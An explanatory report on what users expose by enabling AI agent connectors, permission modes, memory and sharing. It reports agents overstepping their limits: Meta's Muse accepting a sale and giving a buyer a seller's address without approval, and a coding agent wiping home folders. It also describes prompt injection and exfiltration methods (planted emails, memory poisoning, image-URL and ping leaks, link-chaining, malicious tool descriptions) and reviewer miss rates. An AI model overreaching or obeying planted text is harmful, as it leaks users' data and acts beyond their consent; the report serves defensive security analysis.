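# What users expose when they turn on optional AI agent features

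## Optional agent features and what a user decides by turning one on

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop, with some of the steps out of the user's sight. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The model chooses a tool, the software around it runs the tool and returns the output, and the model chooses again until it finishes or stops to ask the user. The meaning of "agent" is only now settling. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, still treats the definition as open, but its working description is close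 to Willison's.

An agent that misreads a request can delete files or send messages with the user's own privileges, whereas a chatbot that misreads the same request gives a poor answer. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a paper on the OpenClaw agent and its many imitators, draws this contrast. How much harm such a mistake can do depends on the agent's permissions, which are what the system technically lets it do, whether or not the user wanted it done in this case. Users grant permissions by switching on optional features or by leaving default settings unchanged.

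### Five kinds of feature

Some tools, such as those for running code or creating files, come with the product. Others come from outside developers as plugins or "skills". An added tool brings in someone else's software, and its output goes straight into the text the model works from. The Frontier Model Forum therefore counts a compromised tool as both a malicious-code threat and a channel for feeding the agent false instructions.

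A **connector** gives the agent access to an outside account or service, such as email or cloud storage. One connector usually includes many tools. The *Gmail* entry in Anthropic's directory of connectors for its assistant Claude lists at least nineteen, including ones for searching threads, creating filters, marking messages as spam, and forwarding and sending email.

A **permission mode** is a setting that determines whether an agent's actions wait for the user, go to an automated reviewer, or run unchecked. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes all three for an agent that works inside a web browser. In manual mode, the user gets an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny one action, while the agent works. In automatic mode, an automated reviewer, which is a model, checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it, or passes it to the user. In full access mode,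 actions run with no approval prompt and no automated reviewer. Users can also write a standing rule, such as "always allow actions on this site", which sets in advance whether the agent may take a whole class of later actions, must ask first, or may never take them. Such rules appeal to users partly because they reduce approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval prompts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems, Michael and Roesner (2026) warn that people who face too many prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant too much.

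**Memory and background running.** Memory carries information from one session into later ones. Background running lets the agent work when the user is not looking, either on a schedule or continuously, as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's "dots" do. With both features, a user's choice can keep having effects long after it is made. If a false statement gets into memory, the agent can keep acting on it long after the source is gone.

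Sharing a link to a conversation, publishing a page or adding an agent to a group channel changes who can see what the agent produces. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* describes a version of Claude for shared channels that reads documents and email in any channel where the connector is on, using its own credential rather than a person's. A colleague in the channel may therefore get an answer drawn from a file they could not have opened themselves.

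### Connecting an email account

Marta, an invented user, keeps the accounts of a small lettings agency. She connects her Gmail account to Claude because she wants the total of last quarter's invoices from one plumber.

The connection uses OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets an app use an account without receiving its password. The app sends Google a list of the permissions it is requesting, which Google calls scopes. Marta signs in, sees the list on a consent screen and agrees. Google's server then issues the app an access token, a digital key that works only for the operations and data within the approved scopes.

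Google's narrowest Gmail scopes cover little more than labels. Others let an app view messages and settings, or read, compose and send mail, and the widest also allows permanent deletion. Google advises developers to pick the narrowest scope that will do. Marta's task only requires reading some of her mail. Yet according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Google's screen mentions permission to send, and the connector can draft, send, reply to and forward mail. No scope on Google's list limits an app to one sender or one quarter, so even a read-only grant would open the whole mailbox, including tenants' bank details, doctor's letters and password resets.

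Anthropic's software limits how Claude uses this access. Anthropic says Claude retrieves the minimum it needs and, by default, asks before sending anything. In Auto mode, it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organization requires approval, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. These limits apply only within Anthropic's product and do not reduce the access Marta granted through Google. ChatGPT's settings are also separate from the provider's permissions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that a stricter setting in ChatGPT does not revoke access the user has already granted at the provider.

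The app's access to Marta's account can continue after the task ends. Access tokens expire, but an app can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a working draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, notes that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when such authorizations expire. Google has its own rules. According to *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a guide from the software company Unified.to, the events that end access include six months of inactivity, revocation by the user, and a password change if the grant includes Gmail. An agent that Marta uses once a month would never reach the six-month limit. Google sometimes offers a time limit at consent, and she can remove the app from her account page at any time.

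Removing an app's access stops it from reading more data but does not delete what it has already copied. Google tells users that they may have to ask the app's developer to delete that data. Anthropic keeps retrieved mail with the chat until the user deletes the chat. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app from ChatGPT leaves existing chats, saved files and memories in place. Disconnecting therefore ends only the access, and the copies and any memories drawn from them each have to be deleted separately.

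Marta also doesn't set the terms alone, because vendors change what a connector does. Anthropic's earlier documentation described a Gmail connector that could read email but not create, send or modify it. According to Powerdrill's *Claude Gmail and Google Drive Connectors* (2026), Anthropic announced on August 18, 2026, that Claude could now send email. Whether a change like that brings up a new consent screen depends on the original grant. A token works only within its scopes, so a vendor with a read-only grant has to ask again, while a vendor whose grant already includes sending can add a "send" tool without a new consent screen from Google. Vendors also change defaults. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic announced that automated review had become the starting mode of its coding agent on most paid plans.

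If Marta's account belongs to her employer, an administrator also makes some of these decisions. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must enable the connector before any member can use it, and decides whether members may let Claude send mail without asking each time. The employer's Google administrator can separately block or trust the app. A workplace account can also allow more access, since many apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

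### Permission, request, action and audience

Four facts about Marta's session are easy to run together, partly because a user normally sees only the request and the final answer.

| Question | Marta's case | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | Read, send and forward any message in the mailbox | Google's grant, the connector's tools, the permission mode |
| What did she ask for? | One plumber's invoices, added up | Her request, and what she took for granted in making it |
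| What did it do? | Perhaps opened forty messages, two of them from her bank | A record of tool calls, if the vendor keeps and shows one |
| Who can see the result? | Marta, anyone with a link she has shared, on some plans an administrator | Sharing settings and workspace rules |

Marta can't tell from a correct total which other messages the agent opened to calculate it. A private chat window also doesn't guarantee that only the user can see the conversation, because on some of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, authorized administrators can obtain records of conversations and of the requests sent to apps.

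An agent overreaches when it takes an action that it had permission to take but that the user's task did not call for. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reported that Matt Robb, a Toronto man, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. This is better described as overreach than as finishing the job, because Robb had asked for help with bargaining and had approved neither the deal nor the visit. Such cases can be hard to classify, though, since a pickup does need an address.

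### Three sources of harm

Prompt injection is text planted in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one body of text, with no reliable way to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Suppose a stranger sends Marta an email with a hidden line telling any AI system that opens it to find and forward bank statements. Her agent opens the message while searching for invoices and may obey. The stranger doesn't need her password or a flaw in Gmail, because the agent already has access. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent asked to answer the night's email ends up sharing the user's bank statements. It also warns that broad requests, such as telling an agent to take whatever action is needed, make these attacks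 easier. Vendors train models to ignore planted instructions and run monitors to catch them, but OpenAI describes the problem as unsolved.

An outside attacker can cause harm by this route or through a malicious tool, but an agent can also cause harm without an attacker by overreaching. Li and colleagues call this "harmful misoperation" and trace it to vague or incomplete goals, where the agent fills in what the user left out and then deletes the wrong files or writes to the wrong person. A third source of harm is a setting that opens data to strangers. Marta might publish the agent's spreadsheet at a link that anyone can open, or a hobbyist might run an agent at home and leave its control page on the internet with no password. The agent may have done exactly what its user asked, but the result is still an exposure, meaning that people the user didn't intend to give access can reach the data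 or control the agent, whether or not anyone has done so.

The distinction matters because a safeguard against one source can be useless against another. A filter that detects planted instructions won't catch an agent's honest misreading. An approval prompt can stop a bad email whatever its cause, provided the user reads the prompt, but no prompt appears when a stranger opens a page that Marta published last month. Narrower permissions help against both attacks and overreach. If the agent can write only to approved recipients, one of the limits the Frontier Model Forum suggests, neither a planted instruction nor a mistake can send her statements to an unknown address. Adding a permission, however, can open more routes out than the one it names. Designers have given exposure the least attention. Michael and Roesner sorted 21 proposed permission systems by the adversary each one guards against,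 and found outside content, third-party tools, the vendor, and an agent that errs or follows injected instructions, but not a stranger who opens what the user has shared.

### Kinds of evidence

One way to assess what users expose is to list an agent's tools and permissions and work out which sequences of actions could leak or destroy data. This can show that such harm is possible, as with Marta's inbox, but not how often it happens. To help estimate the frequency, researchers place an agent in a simulated mailbox or computer, vary its access, and count the failures. The results apply to the tasks, attacks and model tested, and vendors replace models every few months.

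Experiments on people test whether a default, a warning or a prompt changes what users choose. Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the design rather than to the kind of person who picked it, but participants using a made-up account have less to lose than Marta does. Usage logs record what large numbers of customers do with their own data, but they don't show why, and the vendor usually decides which figures to publish. Interviews can provide those reasons, though they cover few people and rely on imperfect memories. Hands-on product reviews also belong in this group because reviewers check whether a setting does what its label says.

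Internet scans count the agents and shared conversations that anyone can reach at a given moment. They don't show whether an intruder had already accessed them, and often don't show whether the owner meant them to be public. Incident reports describe harm that wasn't staged, so they are the best evidence that a failure happens outside the laboratory. They are weak evidence of how often it happens, because the press covers the striking cases and nobody has counted the uneventful sessions.

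## Why one more permission can add more risk than it seems to

Settings pages list permissions one at a time, and most people judge them that way. An agent can't leak private data if it can read a user's files but has no way to send anything out, or if it can browse the web but sees nothing private. If it can both read the files and browse the web, a stranger who controls a web page may be able to get the files.

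*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves, in a formal model, that capabilities that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose capabilities *a* and *b* together make a forbidden result possible, though neither does so alone. An agent with only one of them passes a safety check, but an agent with both fails. The proof needs only those two capabilities, the forbidden result and one rule joining them. It can't show how often real features combine to create such a risk. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera's checking method is the subject of a provisional patent.

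*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes the same gap in two tool servers, which are programs that supply an agent with tools. Both servers work correctly and exchange only well-formed messages with the agent, but the agent connects them into a path from an attacker's web page to the user's local files and out over the network. Testing either server alone would not reveal this path.

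### The lethal trifecta

The best-known version of this argument is about data theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warned users against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could put in front of the model. In an attack, the agent follows instructions planted in this content, uses its access to fetch private data, and sends the data out through the outside channel. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

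Each ingredient covers more than its name suggests. Email is private data, but it is also untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can write to the agent. Ways to send data out are the hardest to recognize. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or shows the user a link to click, because the web address can carry stolen text. If an agent loads an image from an address that ends in Marta's account number, whoever runs that server receives the number, whether or not an image comes back. A single connector can supply all three ingredients. GitHub's official connector let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, read private code, and publish proposed changes that could contain that code.

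Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, and reported that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A vendor can do that within its own product, but it can't do much for a user who combines one company's email connector with another company's browsing tool. Willison also distrusted filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording the planted text until one version gets through. He advised users to avoid the combination entirely.

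### The Rule of Two

Four months later, Meta published a similar rule for developers. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means making a lasting change, such as deleting a file or placing an order. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta intends the limit to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

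Meta modeled the rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers not to combine all three of untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and an unsafe programming language, meaning one in which a malformed input can let an attacker take over the program. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, traces that guideline to 2019. A browser developer can often comply by rewriting code in a safer language. Language models don't reliably separate instructions from data, so agent developers have no equivalent fix and must restrict what the agent reads, what it can reach or what it can do.

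Meta's rule covers more kinds of harm than Willison's trifecta. The trifecta concerns only data theft, whereas Meta's property C also covers a planted instruction to empty a mailbox or buy something, even if no data leaves. Willison welcomed that addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's rule is also more permissive. It allows all three properties together under supervision, and it counts them per session, so a product can have all three over the course of a day.

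Meta applies the rule to an imagined email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. They could run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. They could also restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting C would barely affect Marta, the lettings agent from the earlier example, because the assistant doesn't need to send email to add up a plumber's invoices.

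Within days, Meta revised its post, changing the diagram's label for every overlap of two properties from "safe" to "lower risk". Willison had objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, had replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change things only where the changes don't matter, such as in an isolated test environment. His reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". An agent that reads web pages and posts to Marta's public business account sees no secrets, so a developer who took B to mean private data would let it run. On Ayzenberg's reading, the account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties.

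Applying the rule to each session separately can miss risks when an agent has memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which an attacker used text planted in a document or website to add instructions to the app's memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image. Starting a new session didn't stop this because the instructions were still in memory. A developer who applies the rule session by session therefore also has to treat memory as a possible untrusted input.

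### Counting leak routes

A short calculation shows how quickly combinations multiply. Call one private source, one untrusted entry and one outlet a leak route. For an agent with *P* private sources, *U* untrusted entries and *S* outlets for sending data,

routes = *P* × *U* × *S*

Suppose Marta doesn't start with Gmail but first gives her agent access to her files and to a calendar that accepts outside invitations, and suppose the agent has no outlet yet. Both the files and the calendar hold private data. The calendar is also an untrusted entry, because a stranger can write anything in an invitation. She then adds web browsing, which brings in untrusted pages and can carry data out in its requests. Finally, she adds email, which is a private source, an untrusted entry and an outlet.

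| Features available to the agent | *P* | *U* | *S* | Leak routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and calendar | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Files, calendar and web browsing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Files, calendar, web browsing and email | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

Web browsing adds four routes and email adds fourteen. Only one of the fourteen uses email alone, through a message containing instructions for the agent to forward other messages. The other thirteen combine email with something Marta had already allowed. For instance, a calendar invitation might contain instructions for the agent to email a file to a stranger. Google's consent screen for Gmail can't list those thirteen routes because they depend on features outside Gmail.

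The effect of a new permission therefore depends on the ones already in place. If Marta had added email without web browsing, she would have had 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 routes. In general, one more private source adds *U* × *S* routes (six in her full setup), one more untrusted entry adds *P* × *S* (six), and one more outlet adds *P* × *U* (nine). Removing an outlet therefore eliminates the most routes in her case. If email becomes read-only, the total falls from 18 to 9, and if the browser can no longer send data out either, it falls to 0. Marta could also divide the work among three separate agents, one with files and calendar, one with the web and one with email. The first two would have no routes and the email agent would have one, as long as nothing passed between the agents.

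These numbers count routes, not probabilities, so eighteen routes don't make a leak four and a half times as likely as four do. The routes aren't independent, because each one requires the same model to follow planted instructions, and a model that reliably refused would block all eighteen. The formula also gives a route to a lunch appointment the same weight as a route to a bank statement.

In *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for agents, for ten risky combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Individually, 651 skills passed, but the scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills as risky. A person then audited a sample of 200 matches with help from two language models. After weighting the results, the researchers estimated that only 18.2%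 of the matches were real risks, which they project to about 4% of all pairs. The scanner greatly overstated the danger, but checking skills one at a time would have missed all the risky pairs.

Wang and colleagues also asked models directly to carry out one kind of risky chain. Some did and others refused. The installed skills determined what the agent could do, but whether it carried out the chain depended more on the model than on the particular pair of skills.

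If models stopped obeying planted text, leak routes would matter much less. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 injection attempts in a commissioned test succeeded against its models in Claude Code's automatic mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested that the announcement could have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) said he would like to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he doubted any automatic mode could stop. In it, a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second program before testing, and that program copies the user's data.

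A count of routes is also too low if the list of features leaves out an outlet, and outlets are easy to miss. Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although these emails went only to the user, they could contain images hosted elsewhere, and when the user opened one, the requests for those images could carry data to an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from Claude Code, which asked for approval before many network commands but let "ping" run without it. Ping checks whether another computer responds, and an attacker could have the agent put a stolen password or key in the name of the computer it looked up. If Marta's chat window loads images from any address, her files and calendar already have 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 routes.

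### Least privilege, the confused deputy and lasting authority

**Least privilege** is the security principle that each person or program should have only the permissions required for the task. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) dates the principle's formal statement to the 1970s. The principle works fairly well for a phone app, because the app has a fixed set of tasks and its developer can list the permissions those tasks need.

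An agent has no such fixed list of permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions it needs change. By then, the agent may have read a stranger's comments, which could influence any new permissions it proposes for itself. Wiping what it has read would be safer but would throw away useful work.

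Agents typically keep access to every tool, whether or not the task needs it. Christodorescu and colleagues quote OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors needed for the current task. The advice is sound, but it leaves the work to users like Marta, who would have to turn off web browsing before asking about invoices and turn it back on later. Parisel adds that permission reviews can miss indirect power, since an agent with no access to some data may still be allowed to approve someone else's access to it.

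A **confused deputy** is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which *Conflux* (2026) and other work on agents still cite. In Hardy's example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a system folder that also held billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

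Marta's agent fails in the same way if it obeys a planted email, because Google accepts its token no matter who prompted the action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, and that they must check whom an agent is acting for. In a public-facing service, the user may be the one exploiting the deputy. Michael and Roesner note that someone could use a customer service agent as a proxy for malicious acts, so an agent's permissions shouldn't depend only on what its current user wants.

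A malicious tool can also exploit the agent's access to other tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack by a tool that has no access to the user's files. The tool's description, which the model reads and the user may see only in part, contains hidden instructions to open files with a different, trusted tool and pass the contents along. The malicious tool's own limited permissions therefore give the user little protection, because it can use those of every other tool connected to the agent. Its maker can also show a harmless description when the user approves the tool and change it afterward.

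Permissions often outlast the task too, and not only through the access tokens in Marta's Google account. Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026. A new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored its access to folders. They found no way to revoke that access permanently within the app. Old permissions also combine with new ones. If Marta allowed web browsing in the spring to check property listings and connected email in the autumn for invoices, her agent has the routes that the two create together, even if none of her tasks needed both.

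### Labels that decide where data may go

Least privilege determines what an agent can open but not where the contents go afterward, and many tasks require access to sensitive data. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one service. An ordinary permission can only grant or refuse the key. The user needs a narrower rule that lets the agent send the key only to that service.

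**Information flow control** enforces rules of this kind by labeling each piece of data with how confidential it is and how far to trust its origin. When the agent combines several pieces, the result inherits all their restrictions. Before each tool call, ordinary software outside the model checks the labels against the rules for the destination. The plumber's invoices would be labeled "confidential" and "untrusted", and so would the total. The software would let the agent show Marta the total but stop it from sending the invoices to an unknown address, however persuasive the planted text was. The agent keeps all its sources and outlets, but the rules forbid particular flows between them.

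CaMeL and FIDES are two such designs. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that CaMeL works out the steps from the user's request and uses a custom interpreter to stop untrusted data from changing them. For Marta, the plan might be to find the plumber's emails, extract the amounts and add them. An email couldn't add a forwarding step, though it could give a false amount. FIDES lets the agent adjust its plan as it reads, and checks the labels at each step.

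Both designs give up some flexibility. If the plumber's email said that a corrected invoice was on his website, a human assistant would probably look there, but an agent with a fixed plan might have no step that allowed it to. Checking labels during the task avoids a fixed plan, but the output has to inherit the labels of every input, because language models mix everything they read and nobody can yet tell which input produced which part of the output. Before long everything carries the strictest labels, which researchers call label explosion, and the system blocks useful work along with the leaks.

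Someone also has to choose the labels and decide when to remove them. Michael and Roesner found that systems with security labels often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools. Marta might consider a tenant's phone number private while the system treats it as harmless. Asking her to approve each exception instead would bring back the prompts that users tire of reading.

Labels can also prevent leaks when several agents share work. If one agent reads private data and another has internet access, neither can leak the data alone, but the first can pass it to the second in a file. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the labels stay with the file. When the second agent reads the file and tries to connect to the network, the system blocks the connection unless an authorized step has removed the sensitive content. This protection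 is guaranteed only if every file, tool and program the agents use passes through the same controls.

### Useful agents that need the full combination

One objection is that these rules forbid the agents people most want. An email assistant, for example, reads messages from strangers, sees private correspondence and sends replies. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts agents, since business tasks often mix private records with supplier documents or customer emails. Meta concedes that some uses in high demand don't fit its rule, such as background processes, where stopping for human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

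Defenders of the rules reply that a developer can weaken one ingredient without removing it. Marta's agent could reply to existing tenants and save every other message as a draft. Meta's rule also lets an agent's permissions change during a task. For example, the agent could research on the open web without access to private data, then gain that access and permanently lose the ability to communicate. Willison argues that restricting the ways data can leave usually reduces usefulness the least. He praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal accounts in June 2026 and limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. Planted text can still distort an answer in that mode. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode involves tradeoffs in functionality and is better suited to people at elevated risk than to users in general.

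Even carefully restricted web access can leak personal data. Anthropic limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages the tool had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and text that persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. The method also revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, which made it slightly less useful.

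Restricting an agent's permissions can make it less useful, but that doesn't make the combination of permissions any safer. An email assistant can keep much of its usefulness if its recipients are limited and a person reviews its drafts. Human review works less well for an agent that runs overnight or asks for dozens of approvals, and Meta itself warns that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

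### Harm with no attacker

The other objection is that the rules miss ordinary mistakes. A single permission to write or delete is enough for accidental damage. An agent with access only to Marta's files has no leak routes, but it can still delete the wrong folder if she asks it to tidy up. Agents can also disclose data by mistake. When Muse gave a buyer a seller's home address, nobody had planted an instruction. Because such mistakes don't need an untrusted entry, the number of ways an agent could disclose data by accident is *P* × *S*, which is zero, two and six for Marta's three setups.

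Meta acknowledges this limit, listing agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that its Rule of Two doesn't address and calling the rule a supplement to least privilege. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent can reach some of a company's live systems and change them with few human interruptions. The agent satisfies the rule because it reads only trusted data, but if it misunderstands a request, it can damage those systems without any attacker.

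*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that limits on an agent's actions should apply whether those actions result from an attack, a model's error or a model pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that can't delete files won't delete them in any of these cases. But such limits work only when someone can state in advance what the agent must never do. A rule against sending a home address to anyone, for example, would also stop a seller's agent from arranging a pickup the seller had agreed to.

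## Tests of agents given more and less access

Some tests give the same model the same tasks under different permission modes, so differences in the results come from the checks around the model.

### Prompt injection with and without a reviewer

Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, ran the most direct comparison, and Anthropic published the results in August 2026. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each, against Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or fraud.

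In full access mode, 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (137 of 720), compared with 5.83% (42 of 720) with an automated reviewer. Anthropic reported that in automatic mode, none of the 720 attacks on each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 succeeded. Without a reviewer, Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attacks if the average covers the same three models. A drop from two successes to none is too small to show that the reviewer helped Claude. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of mode, since Claude without a reviewer resisted a larger share of attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with one.

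Anthropic paid for a test in which its own models did best. Both products used the same browser integration, built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as measuring the models rather than the full products. Success rates differed between tasks where tools returned text and tasks where the agent used a browser through screenshots. OpenAI's models did worse in the browser, so leaving out the safeguards may have hurt OpenAI's results more. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results came out.

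Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, and didn't tune them to the models under test. This tests whether known attacks carry over to new models, but a determined attacker would refine the text against the model the victim uses.

The reviewer isn't the only difference between the two modes. In Claude Code, automatic mode also scans what tools return and warns the agent about suspected planted instructions. In Codex, full access can mean the agent works without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and networks a command can reach. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had wiped some users' home folders in that setup. The figures compare whole settings, which is what users choose between, but they don't isolate the reviewer's effect.

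### From one attack to many

A 5.83% success rate sounds low, but an agent that reads email every day may meet many attacks. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For ten attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer, that is 1 − 0.9417¹⁰, or about 45%.

| Model and permission mode | Success rate per attack | At least one success in ten independent attacks |
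|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access mode | 19.03% | about 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automated reviewer | 5.83% | about 45% |
| Recent Claude models, full access mode | 0.09% on average | about 0.9% |
| Recent Claude models, automated reviewer | 0 of 720 | between 0 and about 4% |

The last row gives a range because zero successes don't prove a rate of zero. With a true rate of 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about one time in twenty, so 0.4% is roughly the highest plausible rate. That limit is higher if runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. If all ten runs of a scenario always did, the test would amount to only 72 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Ten independent attacks at that rate would succeed at least once about 34% of the time.

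Real attacks aren't independent. Suppose four of the 72 scenarios always worked against a model and the other 68 never did. The average success rate would be 5.6%, close to the measured figure for GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer. An attacker who picked one scenario at random and tried it ten times would have the same 5.6% chance of success, because repeating it wouldn't help. Once attackers found one of the four, however, they would succeed every time and could use it against everyone with the same model and settings. Attackers can test texts on their own accounts and send only what works, though vendors can block a successful text once they discover it. The 45% and 88% figures therefore show how quickly modest rates add up, but they don't predict the risk to Marta's inbox.

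Testers can avoid part of this problem by measuring repeated attempts directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. Less than two months after the Trajectory Labs test, OpenAI had a model that was considerably harder to hijack, though a persistent attacker could still succeed.

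Tests from outside the vendors gave less uniform results. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (October 2026) compared coding agents with their security mechanisms off and on. On one Claude Code task, the mechanisms cut successful attacks from ten in ten to none, but on several others all ten attacks succeeded either way. On a takeaway-ordering task, successful attacks fell from two in ten to none, but the agent's score on the task itself fell from 82% to 20%. These rates are imprecise because each task had only ten or twenty attacks, but they show that the same protections can work on one task and fail on another. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger's attacks on Opus 5 in automatic mode succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of runs.

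Rehberger's result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' result of zero in 720, because Trajectory Labs measured resistance to a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one that would work against a particular product.

### Access without an attacker

Other tests measure overreach. Suppose Marta asks an agent with access to her office's shared folder to delete old drafts. The agent is more likely to delete her colleagues' drafts too if it treats being able to delete a file as permission to delete it.

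*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but something else is not, such as whose files the agent may touch. The requests are to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. An answer key lists the permitted targets.

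In April 2026, Ji and colleagues reported that Claude Code's automatic mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the answer key. This was partly because Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, so 36.8% of all actions that changed something never reached the reviewer. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of those outside the permitted scope and blocked 31.9% of those within it.

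Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports much lower figures. The reviewer missed 17% of overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Anthropic drew the ordinary actions from 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The overreaching ones were 52 actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. Because that sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the tasks. They chose ambiguous requests on purpose, while most requests in Anthropic's sample were probably clearer. Neither study's miss rate applies to every user, since the rate depends on how much the user leaves unspecified.

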